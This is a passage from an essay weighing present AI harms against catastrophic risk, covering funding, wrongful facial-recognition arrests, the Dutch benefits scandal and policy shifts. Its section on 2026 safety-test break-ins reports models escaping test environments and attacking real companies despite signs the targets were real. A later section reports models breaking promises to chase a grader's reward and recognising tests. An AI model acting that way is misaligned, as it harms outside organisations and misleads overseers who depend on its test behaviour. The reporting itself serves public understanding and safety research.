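Grants are easier to trace than attention. The Ford Foundation and the MacArthur Foundation are two of the main funders of AI ethics organisations, and both kept giving after the letters. Ford gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, raising the yearly amount from about $114,000 to about $443,000. Its support for DAIR rose from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two. MacArthur gave AI for the People, another justice organisation, a two-year grant of $200,000 in 2021 and one of $350,000 in 2023.

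These are well-known groups, and smaller ones may have done worse. Foundations can also take months to approve a grant, so Ford may have settled the August awards before extinction was much in the news. But larger commitments came later. On 1 November 2023, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms and its effects on the public. In October 2025, a group of ten, again including Ford and MacArthur, launched Humanity AI, with $500 million to spend over five years. The two sums may overlap, and Humanity AI also covers education and culture, so tech justice groups will receive only part of the money.

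The best figure for safety spending is still Justen's, which puts Open Philanthropy's total since 2016 at $530 million. Humanity AI has promised nearly as much in half the time, though this compares money promised with money already spent. The comparison also leaves out what AI companies spend on their own safety teams. They don't publish that spending in a comparable form, and it may well be larger than either sum.

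Most of this philanthropic money comes from separate sources. Open Philanthropy's money comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. If they had never heard of AI risk, they would probably have given the money to another of effective altruism's causes, such as global health or farm animal welfare. Ford and MacArthur have long funded civil rights and social justice. The distraction argument would be much stronger if a foundation had ended its grants for work on discrimination and moved the money to AI safety, but the Ford and MacArthur grants went to work on present harms.

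Work on present harms and work on AI safety sometimes draw on the same money. The US National Science Foundation has paid for research on fairness, in a programme with Amazon, and for research on safe learning systems, in a later programme with Open Philanthropy. A technology company also has one budget for all its researchers. But the best-known cuts to corporate ethics teams came too early for the letters to have caused them. Twitter dissolved its machine learning ethics team in November 2022, and Microsoft had laid off its ethics and society team by the middle of March 2023. Companies have been willing to cut either kind of work when it conflicted with their other goals. In May 2024 OpenAI disbanded the team it had set up to work on controlling superintelligent systems.

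Work on extinction risk and work on present harms also draw on a shared supply of people's time, which nobody has measured well. A talented graduate who joins a safety laboratory might otherwise have worked on discrimination, or might have gone to a bank. Fellowships and high salaries make it easier to choose safety work, so the two fields could be competing for people in a way that foundations' accounts would not show.

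### The renamed institutes

One public body did drop a present harm from its work. The British government set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023. The institute's founding document listed biased outputs and systemic discrimination among the things it would test for, along with dangerous capabilities and loss of control. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It would instead concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team would work with the Home Office on criminal misuse.

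Critics of AI safety can point out that the institute's new priorities look a lot like the safety community's. Many of the institute's researchers came from that community, and it continued to work on loss of control. The government also justified the change by ranking harms and leaving bias out of "the most serious risks". Years of argument that catastrophe matters more than discrimination may have made that ranking easier to defend.

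The timing suggests another explanation. Three days earlier, the US vice president, JD Vance, had told other leaders at an AI summit in Paris that he was there to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the summit's declaration, and Kyle presented the new name as part of a plan for economic growth. The government removed the word "safety" from the name, which the safety community is unlikely to have asked for. People worried about extinction also had little reason to want work on freedom of speech ruled out, but ruling it out addressed American complaints that oversight of AI was a form of censorship. This evidence is circumstantial, because no published document explains why bias was left out.

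The change may also have been smaller than it looked. Kyle said the institute's work would not change, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. Britain's equality and data protection regulators still had legal powers over discrimination by automated systems. But bias was no longer a focus of the government's best-equipped AI laboratory. This matters most for the newest models, because few other public bodies can test them before release.

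The United States is a useful comparison because its new administration was hostile to both communities. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. In March, WIRED reported that new instructions to scientists working with the US AI Safety Institute dropped "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills expected of them and added a request to reduce "ideological bias". In April, the National Science Foundation began cancelling grants for research on diversity and misinformation. In June, the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The administration's AI Action Plan, published in July, called for removing references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the government's guidance on managing AI risk.

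When the safety community lost its influence in Washington, work on fairness lost ground too. If that community had been pushing fairness off the agenda, work on fairness should have gained ground instead. The cancelled grants are probably the clearest case in these years of researchers who study present harms losing money. The officials who cancelled them objected to the research itself and were not saving the money for work on extinction.

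The AI safety community lost less than the tech justice community, however. The American centre still had the job of testing models for risks to national security, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, and the Action Plan supported research on interpretability and control. In both countries, officials could relabel much of AI safety as security and carry on with it, but they had no similar label for work on discrimination. A government that wants to do less about AI will find it easier to keep the work its defence ministry values, and safety researchers can benefit from this without having campaigned against fairness.

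## What AI systems have been recorded doing

Tech justice advocates can name people AI systems have already harmed, and courts and official inquiries have examined many of these cases. AI safety researchers mostly cite *precursors*, smaller events that resemble an early step towards catastrophe.

### Face recognition and wrongful arrests

The best-known measurement of bias in face analysis is *Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. They used photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries to test commercial programs from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ that guess a person's sex. The highest error rate of any program was 34.7 per cent for darker-skinned women and 0.8 per cent for lighter-skinned men.

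The companies improved their software within about a year. When Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test for *Actionable Auditing* (2019), the companies' error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon's program, which the first study had not covered, misclassified 31.4 per cent of darker-skinned women. The difference suggests that publishing the first results pushed the named companies to act.

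Police use a different kind of program, which compares a suspect's picture with a large collection of photographs and lists the closest matches. The dangerous error is a false positive, a match between two different people. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested 189 algorithms and found that many produced 10 to 100 times more false positives for Black and Asian faces than for white ones. Even a low error rate matters when the collection is large. If a program wrongly matches one pair of faces in a million, a search of ten million photographs will turn up about ten innocent people.

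Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* reports that the top-ranked facial recognition algorithms have improved and now show very small differences between groups in NIST's tests. But police forces don't always use the best algorithms. According to INCLO, an international network of civil liberties organisations, British police used an algorithm for years although they knew it was biased, and lobbied to keep it.

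Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months in jail after one such arrest, for an assault he did not commit, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*. In July 2025 US marshals arrested Angela Lipps at gunpoint in Tennessee while she was looking after four young children. She spent six months in jail and is suing the city of Fargo and a detective for $10 million, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake*.

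Courts have begun to limit what police can do with a face recognition match. Alain Vizcay Osorio was arrested in Kentucky in 2024 on suspicion of cheque fraud, and prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank. In November 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss his lawsuit against the detective. The judge wrote that the constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). The ruling does not decide whether the detective is liable. Osorio's complaint says that the police department already had a policy of treating matches only as leads, so the policy may not have been enough to prevent his arrest.

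Detroit changed how its police use face recognition after three wrongful arrests and a legal settlement in 2024. The police have made 91 per cent fewer face recognition searches since 2023, according to the OECD's *Detroit Police Facial Recognition Misidentifications Lead to Lawsuits and Policy Changes* (2026), an entry in an international monitor of AI incidents.

### Why the totals disagree

Nobody knows how many people in the United States have been wrongly arrested because of facial recognition errors. The *Washington Post* had found at least eight by January 2025, according to the OECD's *AI Facial Recognition Error Leads to Wrongful Arrests in the US* (2025). The Federation of American Scientists' figure for March 2026 was at least nine. Biometric Update called Robert Dillon, a white man from Florida who sued in June 2026, the fifteenth person arrested this way. The ACLU of Georgia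 describes how a Ms Williams lost her job after a wrongful arrest, and it knows of at least thirteen other people. The difference between nine and fifteen probably reflects how the organisations compiled their lists, since most of the arrests on them are several years old.

All these totals are probably too low, because police often don't have to disclose that they used the software. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, has an entry on defendants who never learned that the software had contributed to their arrest. Osorio cleared his name because he could show where he had been. An innocent person without an alibi might plead guilty and never be counted.

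Counting incidents instead of people makes the record harder to interpret. The AI Incident Database groups the cases from the *Washington Post* investigation under one incident number, so a chart of its entries would show one incident even though several people went to jail. The OECD monitor uses AI to write its summaries. Its Detroit summary mentions three wrongful arrests, but the explanation below it refers to "potential privacy and surveillance harms".

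Someone who worries mainly about extinction could fairly reply that even 50 wrongful arrests would be few in a country where police make millions of arrests a year, and that human witnesses also pick out the wrong person. But comparing face recognition with witnesses would require an error rate for each, and there is no national figure for how many face recognition searches lead to an arrest. Known victims are mostly Black, so the risk can be higher for one group even if the national total is small.

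### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

A government can do far more damage when it uses software to examine a whole population. From the mid-2000s until 2019, the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded that they repay their childcare benefit. Many were billed tens of thousands of euros, sometimes because of a missing signature. From 2013 the authority used a self-learning program to give applications a risk score, which depended partly on whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Officials then examined the applications with the highest scores. Amnesty International found in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that these officials were not told why an application had received a high score.

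A Dutch parliamentary inquiry published its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month. The Dutch data protection authority found that the tax authority had used nationality in an unlawful and discriminatory way, and fined it €2.75 million in 2021. By 2025 the government had recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims.

That number covers the whole scandal, and nobody can say how many parents would have been unaffected without the program. Officials had pursued families by other means before 2013. The rule that a small mistake could cost a family its entire benefit came from how the authority and the courts interpreted the law.

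Statistics Netherlands found that more than 1,600 children of parents affected by the scandal went into care between 2015 and 2021. But when it compared these families with similar ones, it found no sign that the scandal had made removal more likely.

A sceptic could therefore call this a bureaucratic scandal that happened to involve an algorithm. Tech justice advocates would accept much of that description, because they study what institutions do with technology. Although the harsh rules did not come from the program, it helped determine which families faced them, and it made people without Dutch citizenship more likely to be chosen.

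### Lawsuits over hiring software

The evidence on hiring comes mostly from unresolved lawsuits. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software, and employers rejected him every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. Mobley sued Workday in 2023.

A federal judge in California ruled in July 2024 that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers who used its software. In May 2025 she let Mobley pursue his age discrimination claim on behalf of other applicants aged 40 or over. Workday told the court its software had been involved in rejecting 1.1 billion applications during the relevant period. It denies discrimination and says its customers make the hiring decisions. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates.

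In 2023 the tutoring company iTutorGroup paid $365,000 to settle a claim by the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission that its software automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. More than 200 qualified applicants were turned away. One applicant uncovered the rule by resubmitting the same application with a later date of birth and getting an interview. But a fixed age limit doesn't require machine learning, so this case shows little about how modern AI evaluates applicants.

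Rejected applicants usually see only their own result, while the employer or software company holds the records needed to test whether the software treats groups fairly. In January 2026 two job seekers sued another company, Eightfold, arguing that its scores are consumer reports, which applicants have a legal right to see and correct. If they win, this kind of harm will be easier to count.

### Pollution and data work

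AI can also harm people who never use it. In 2024 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, began running gas turbines to power a data centre in Memphis, near Boxtown, a mostly Black neighbourhood. By the spring of 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center had counted as many as 35 turbines in aerial photographs, and none had an air pollution permit. The county issued a permit for 15 of them that July.

The effect on the air is disputed. Researchers at the University of Tennessee found that peak levels of nitrogen dioxide, which irritates the lungs, had risen by 79 per cent immediately around the site. Tests done for the city found no dangerous levels of the ten pollutants they measured, but they did not measure ozone. Boxtown also has older sources of pollution, so doctors can't trace any one patient's asthma attack to the turbines, and estimates of illness have to come from statistical models.

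*TIME* reported in January 2023 that a contractor called Sama had paid Kenyan workers between $1.32 and $2 an hour to label descriptions of violence and sexual abuse so that OpenAI could make ChatGPT safer. In a separate case about the related work of moderating Facebook, a psychiatrist diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder in more than 140 of the 185 people suing Sama and Meta. People who are ill are more likely to sue, so that proportion can't be applied to all moderators, but the diagnoses are strong evidence that the work injured many of the people in the case.

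### Break-ins during safety tests

The list of incidents that AI safety researchers point to grew quickly in the summer of 2026. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and then entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Anthropic searched its own records and reported on 30 July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations.

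These were security exercises in which a model has to break into a simulated network and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. It ran them without the safeguards that protect its public products. The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that had the same name as the fictional target. Its written reasoning recognised that the company was real, but it carried on and reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data.
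- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. In about an hour, 15 real systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- An unreleased research model broke into a company's application and stopped after concluding that its target was real.

Anthropic at first considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had been told that everything was simulated. It withdrew that interpretation in September, after a longer investigation that also found a fourth incident. Its researchers had restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the record and changed the evidence it saw. When the signs that the targets were real were clearer, the model was more likely to mention possible harm, but it behaved much the same and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

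The researchers also showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the same computer output without the earlier steps of the exercise, and these copies were much more likely to read it as coming from a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and called this biased reasoning and recklessness. Even the research model's restraint may have been luck, because it continued the attack in most of the reruns.

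In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for two newer models. Anthropic found no sign in the four incidents that the models had goals beyond their task, worked together or tried to hide what they had done. Those behaviours matter most in arguments about loss of control.

Critics have reasonable grounds to suspect marketing, since the models were following instructions to hack something and a company can benefit from making its product look powerful. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* quotes an analyst who mocked the announcement as a boast. But the marketing theory does not fit the letter Anthropic also sent to Congress, which blamed the misconfiguration rather than "misaligned goals", because a company that wanted to frighten people would have little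 reason to write it. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the letter and reports that the company later backed away from it.

A test by the British government's AI Security Institute weakens the explanation that everything came from a mistake in the set-up. The institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that in 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. Anthropic's safeguards were off here too, so the result does not show how often the public version would do this.

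These incidents are as hard to count as wrongful arrests. Anthropic's first search found 6 bad runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500, while the rate in the British test was more than one in five. Neither figure is a general rate of misbehaviour, because the exercises differed in whether a model had the means and a reason to go beyond them. The first search also missed the fourth incident, so Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records. Two of the affected organisations did not notice the break-ins until Anthropic told them. Outsiders usually depend on a developer to search its own files and publish what it finds.

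### Models that try to please the grader

An experiment published the same July tests a possible cause of such behaviour. Companies improve models through *reinforcement learning*, in which an automated grader scores a model's attempts and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. A model may learn to do what its developers want, or it may learn to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, the model's behaviour looks the same in both cases.

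*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) separated seeking the grader's reward from following the developers' wishes by changing what a model believed. Researchers at OpenAI and the safety laboratory Apollo Research trained two copies of a model on different invented documents. One set suggested that the grader rewarded finishing a task while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty, and the other suggested the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies a task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. A model that followed only the developers' wishes would break the promise more often when it believed that OpenAI's leaders wanted the task finished.

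They applied this test to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in its training:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version was far more sensitive to the grader's apparent preferences. In coding tests about harmless matters of style, average preference for the grader also rose during training. Another model, which had been trained to cheat on its tasks, shifted towards the grader by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original.

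This is better evidence about causes than an incident report, because the two copies differed only in the documents they had been given. But the findings are limited. The versions of o3 had no safety training, so they were not the ones the public used, and they all came from one training run. The upward trend appeared on only some tasks. Some models also identified the set-up as a test and chose the answer they expected to look good, which makes the behaviour harder to measure.

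Linking this finding to extinction requires a further argument. If a model behaves well because it expects a grader to check, developers can learn less from its good behaviour in tests about what it will do when nobody is checking. That would matter far more for a model that could cause a disaster than for a weak one.

### From precursors to catastrophe

If a city doubles its use of face recognition, researchers can check whether wrongful arrests rise, but nobody can check a forecast of extinction this way.

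Several years without an AI catastrophe would be weak evidence against even a high annual risk. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe were 20 per cent a year, which is higher than most worried experts would put it. The chance of getting through five years without one would still be about 33 per cent (0.8 to the fifth power). Those five years would also be a poor guide to the sixth if AI systems had become much more capable by then.

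Other industries use precursors to estimate the risk of rare disasters. Since 1979 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has studied events such as failed pumps and power cuts at reactors and calculated how likely each was to lead to core damage. The chance of disaster by one route is the chance of the precursor multiplied by the chance that the precursor leads to disaster. Engineers can estimate the second number because they know which pumps and valves would also have to fail and how often each one fails.

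No comparable model exists for AI. Researchers can estimate how often an AI system breaks out of a given test, but not how likely a break-out is to lead to millions of deaths. People who expect extinction and people who think it absurd can accept every fact about the 2026 incidents and still disagree completely about how likely such deaths are after a break-out.

Companies fill the gap with structured arguments. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes a series of claims, including that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that severe, widespread misalignment is very unlikely to have gone undetected. It also lists ways it could be wrong, such as the possibility that models recognise tests more often than the company believes.

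METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined that argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough, rather than because safeguards or alignment training had made them safe. This finding is reassuring about 2026 but less so about later years, because companies are trying to make their models more capable.

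METR reached its own judgements in the review, but it relied entirely on Anthropic's own report for evidence. Anthropic also had the right to veto publication, though it removed nothing. The next month, METR had much wider access for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how far AI was speeding up AI research. This time Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help competitors. Readers have to trust METR's summary, whereas anyone can read the Dutch inquiry or the ruling in Osorio's case.

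A tech justice advocate can fairly object that companies are asking the public to believe in a danger based on evidence they won't publish. Safety researchers share this complaint, but the secrecy doesn't show that the danger is small. Precursors to harm can justify acting before anyone has died, though researchers need to know which ones tend to lead to something worse.

### Weapons and chatbots

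Some recorded events concern both communities, including the reported use of autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person approving each attack. A United Nations panel reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used the Kargu-2, a drone able to attack without a data link to its operator, against retreating fighters. The case is often cited, but the panel did not establish whether the drone had chosen its own targets or killed anyone.

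In April 2024 *+972 Magazine* reported, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, that the Israeli army used a system called Lavender to recommend human targets, and that it had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The officers said the army knew that about 10 per cent of the identifications were wrong, which would mean about 3,700 people were marked by mistake. They also said people often spent only about 20 seconds checking an identification before approving a strike. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists and described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

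A tech justice researcher would see mass surveillance of one population in this account, with deadly errors, while a safety researcher would see a failure of oversight, because a person with 20 seconds to check a machine's decision can do little more than approve it.

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI. His mother sued Character.AI and Google. The defense argued that the chatbot's words were protected speech, but in May 2025 a judge refused to dismiss the case on that ground. The companies agreed in January 2026 to settle with her and several other families, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused his death.

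Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family, and that OpenAI's software had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. OpenAI denies responsibility and says that ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than 100 times.

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users, or about 1.2 million of 800 million people, had conversations with clear signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The figure doesn't measure how many of them ChatGPT harmed, because some people are already in despair when they turn to a chatbot, and some may get help from it. To measure the harm, researchers would have to compare these users with similar people who didn't use a chatbot.

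The two communities would explain such cases differently. Tech justice advocates would point to a company that profits from keeping lonely teenagers talking. Safety researchers would look at the training, and could cite an update to GPT-4o, the model Raine used, that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 because it had made ChatGPT flatter people and agree with them too readily. The company blamed this partly on training that gave too much weight to users' immediate approval. The Raine family's complaint combines the two explanations, alleging that OpenAI designed the product to make users dependent on it and cut safety testing short to release GPT-4o before a rival product from Google.

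## Arguments about which harms should come first

Recorded incidents show that AI already harms people, but they don't establish how likely a catastrophe is. Ranking the two dangers also requires premises about fairness, the number of people affected, and how to act under uncertainty. Most of the arguments are only about which danger should come first, and could be sound even if both are real. Few people in the dispute deny that a wrongful arrest is a harm, and nearly all the arguments about whether a danger is real concern extinction. People disagree about whether advanced AI would escape control, whether anyone has good grounds for thinking so, and whether people could stop it in time.

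### Certainty and fairness

People who put present harms first often begin by arguing that AI systems are injuring people now, while extinction may never happen, and that a society should deal with known injuries before possible ones. The first claim is true, but the second is too strong as a general rule, because it would stop a town from paying for a fire brigade while anyone there was ill.

People can also know that a harm exists without knowing how to prevent it, so money spent on a known harm can fail to help anyone. Osorio, for example, says in his lawsuit that police arrested him despite a policy meant to prevent such mistakes.

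A column in Prospect argues more carefully that people get worse at solving problems the further those problems are from their own experience, as many failed projects in international development show. It concludes that people should be modest about their ability to help distant generations and work first on harms from the systems they are already releasing. The argument is a good reason to expect more from auditing a benefits system than from planning for a machine nobody has built. But it weakens as the feared systems come to resemble existing ones. For example, a researcher who studies why Claude Mythos 5 broke into real companies is also working on a problem close to present experience.

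The argument from fairness is that present harms should come first because they fall mainly on people with little money or power, and helping such people matters more than giving the same help to people who are better off. Philosophers call the second claim *prioritarianism*. The first claim fits much of the record, including the cases of the Dutch parents without citizenship and the Kenyan data workers.

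The best reply to the argument that the worst-off should come first is that a global catastrophe would kill the poor and powerless too. Häggström suggests, while admitting that he is speculating, that people who see politics as a conflict between privileged and marginalised groups may find it hard to take in a danger that would kill everyone equally. This might explain why someone overlooks the reply, but it is irrelevant to whether the worst-off should come first.

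Some claims of justice don't depend on how much total good it would do to meet them. If the police jail the wrong man, they owe him release and compensation, and they can't refuse on the grounds that the money would save more lives elsewhere. This gives governments and companies a strong reason to repair the harms they cause, however large other dangers may be. It is less useful to a foundation that has harmed nobody and has to decide how to divide its grants.

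### Company interests and longtermism

Another argument critics make for putting present harms first is that the public should give warnings about superintelligence less weight if such talk advertises companies' products and helps executives shape the rules. *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (Sinha, 2026) argues that utopian hype and panic about rogue minds share broken metaphors, which "misdirect public concern". *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) argues that the extinction thesis serves mainly to distract people from surveillance and the concentration of computing power.

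In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Torben Swoboda and six colleagues reply that companies in dangerous industries, such as tobacco and energy, have usually played down the risks. They think technology executives dominate policy debates because of money and power, which the executives would have even without talk of extinction. They also argue that the prospect of extinction strengthens the case for regulating companies now. One of the seven works for the Future of Life Institute, so they are not neutral, but they get some support from California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed bills on deepfakes in 2024 and vetoed one on catastrophic risk, partly because he feared it would burden the state's AI companies.

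A company's motives matter for deciding who should write the rules, but they can't show whether its warning is true. This argument therefore supports independent regulators better than it supports ranking one harm above another.

Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres object to the ideas behind the warnings as well as to the companies. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, roughly in the order in which the movements appeared. Torres regards the first four as forms of transhumanism, the hope that people can use technology to overcome the limits of their biology. Gebru and Torres set out their argument in *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024), an article in the journal *First Monday*:

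1. The values behind much of the effort to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with broad abilities like a person's, have their roots in the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century.
2. Many of the eugenicists' prejudices, including racism, sexism and contempt for disabled people, therefore remain widespread in the movement to build AGI.
3. That movement produces systems that harm marginalised groups and concentrate power, and its members use the language of "safety" to avoid accountability.

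"The TESCREAL Bundle" concludes that researchers should work on systems for defined tasks, for which they can develop safety protocols, instead of trying to build AGI. This conclusion doesn't depend on the paper's history linking AGI to eugenics. An engineer can test an X-ray-reading program on a set of X-rays, but nobody can write a complete test for a machine meant to do everything. Yudkowsky, a central figure in rationalism, also thinks nobody should build such a machine with current methods.

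The history cannot settle whether AGI is dangerous, because an idea's origin is poor evidence of whether it is true. Several founders of modern statistics were eugenicists, yet researchers still use their methods to measure discrimination.

The history may be a better guide to whom to trust. Häggström reports that Torres thinks AI safety advocates share the same origins as *accelerationists*, who want AI developed as fast as possible. On this view, even safety advocates who now want a slowdown will join the race once they believe they have solved alignment. Häggström used to find it absurd to group the two together, but he now sees some signs in favour of doing so. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed the 2023 statement on extinction and kept racing to develop AI. The investor Marc Andreessen, a leading accelerationist, has adopted the label "TESCREAList", according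 to Prospect.

Häggström accuses Gebru and Torres of deceptive methods. They quoted Geoffrey Hinton's comparison of machine takeover with bias and discrimination, but left out the end of the sentence, where Hinton says that bias and discrimination "are happening now and need to be confronted urgently".

Longtermism is the part of TESCREAL that most directly affects priorities. Because vastly more people could live in the future than are alive now, it implies that even a tiny cut in the chance of extinction can outweigh a large benefit to people alive today. Critics object that, by this reasoning, someone jailed because of a software error deserves almost no attention.

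That objection is fair, but the case for AI safety doesn't need longtermism. About eight billion people are alive now, and extinction would kill all of them. Häggström still accepts the longtermist argument but has become less keen to use it in public, because it seems roundabout when "all of us, and our loved ones" might die within years. He also fears that talk of people millions of years from now makes the danger sound less urgent. He cites Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, who argued in 2023 that longtermism should play only a limited role in deciding how much governments pay to prevent catastrophes.

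### AI as a normal technology

In 2023, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor said that the pause letter distracted from the real issues. They made a much fuller case in April 2025 in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can keep under control, and that its effects will depend on how people and institutions adopt it. They don't mean that AI is unimportant, since they compare it to electricity and the internet.

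Their main argument is that a new technology's benefits and harms come mostly from the stages after invention, which can take decades. Companies turn the invention into products, and people and organisations then slowly change how they work. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because their owners had to redesign the buildings and reorganise the work. If AI spreads in the same way, governments will have many chances to intervene.

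Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same process to catch dangerous systems. They imagine someone telling a robot to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone gave it control of something important. They treat deception by AI systems as an engineering problem and expect better AI to help detect it.

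If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the harms that tech justice groups campaign against should come first. Discrimination, job losses, mass surveillance and concentrated power "become far more important than the catastrophic ones", because these harms arise when people and organisations use AI to pursue their own interests. Narayanan and Kapoor describe their essay as a statement of a worldview and its predictions as their median expectation, and they don't claim to have proved their view.

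The AI Futures Project, whose scenario *AI 2027* describes superintelligence arriving within a few years, published a long reply titled *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The reply argues that the boldest users determine how fast a technology spreads, whatever the careful ones do. Its example is the social network X, which released an untested update to its chatbot, Grok. The chatbot called itself "MechaHitler" and posted graphic threats for hours. The company took it down briefly, and millions of people went on using it afterwards.

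The two sides also read the same trends differently. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor answered the claim of rapid adoption in September 2025 in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They pointed to a survey in which about 12 per cent of doctors had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11 per cent the year before. Much of the other use was routine work, such as typing up dictated notes.

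*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, disputes the reasoning instead of the figures. It accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but argues that this doesn't mean AI will continue to behave like earlier technologies. This is a sound objection to using the electrification of factories as proof, though the comparison can still show that a powerful invention doesn't always transform society quickly.

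The break-ins of 2026 partly support each side. The models involved had got through earlier testing and still attacked real companies, so ordinary testing did not catch the behaviour as early as Narayanan and Kapoor's robot example suggests. But Anthropic investigated, and its newer models behaved better in a simulation. This is the cycle of failure and redesign the essay describes, though some failures affected outsiders before the redesign.

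Narayanan and Kapoor have also said what would make them more likely to be wrong. In the 2025 newsletter they named *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then build better ones still. They thought the field was nowhere close to it. In July 2026, Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, told a machine learning conference that the framework was correct "unless and until" recursive self-improvement occurred, and that people should take the possibility seriously. METR's November study of Anthropic estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. This makes Narayanan's exception more important, though it is not yet a runaway loop.

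### Whether anyone can estimate the risk

Narayanan and Kapoor's essay also contains the best version of the complaint that nobody can test forecasts of extinction. Its steps are:

1. A well-founded probability needs either a record of similar events, as in car insurance, or an exact model, as in poker.
2. Extinction caused by AI has neither.
3. Estimates of it are therefore personal judgements, and governments should not base policy on them.

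*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, cites the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's estimate of a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe from AI and Dario Amodei's estimate of 10 to 25 per cent. It also cites a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of AI researchers gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task.

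Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a *speculative risk*, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could establish whether it is. They compare it to the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements then settled whether it would. They say nuclear war is different because more observation is unlikely to remove the uncertainty about it.

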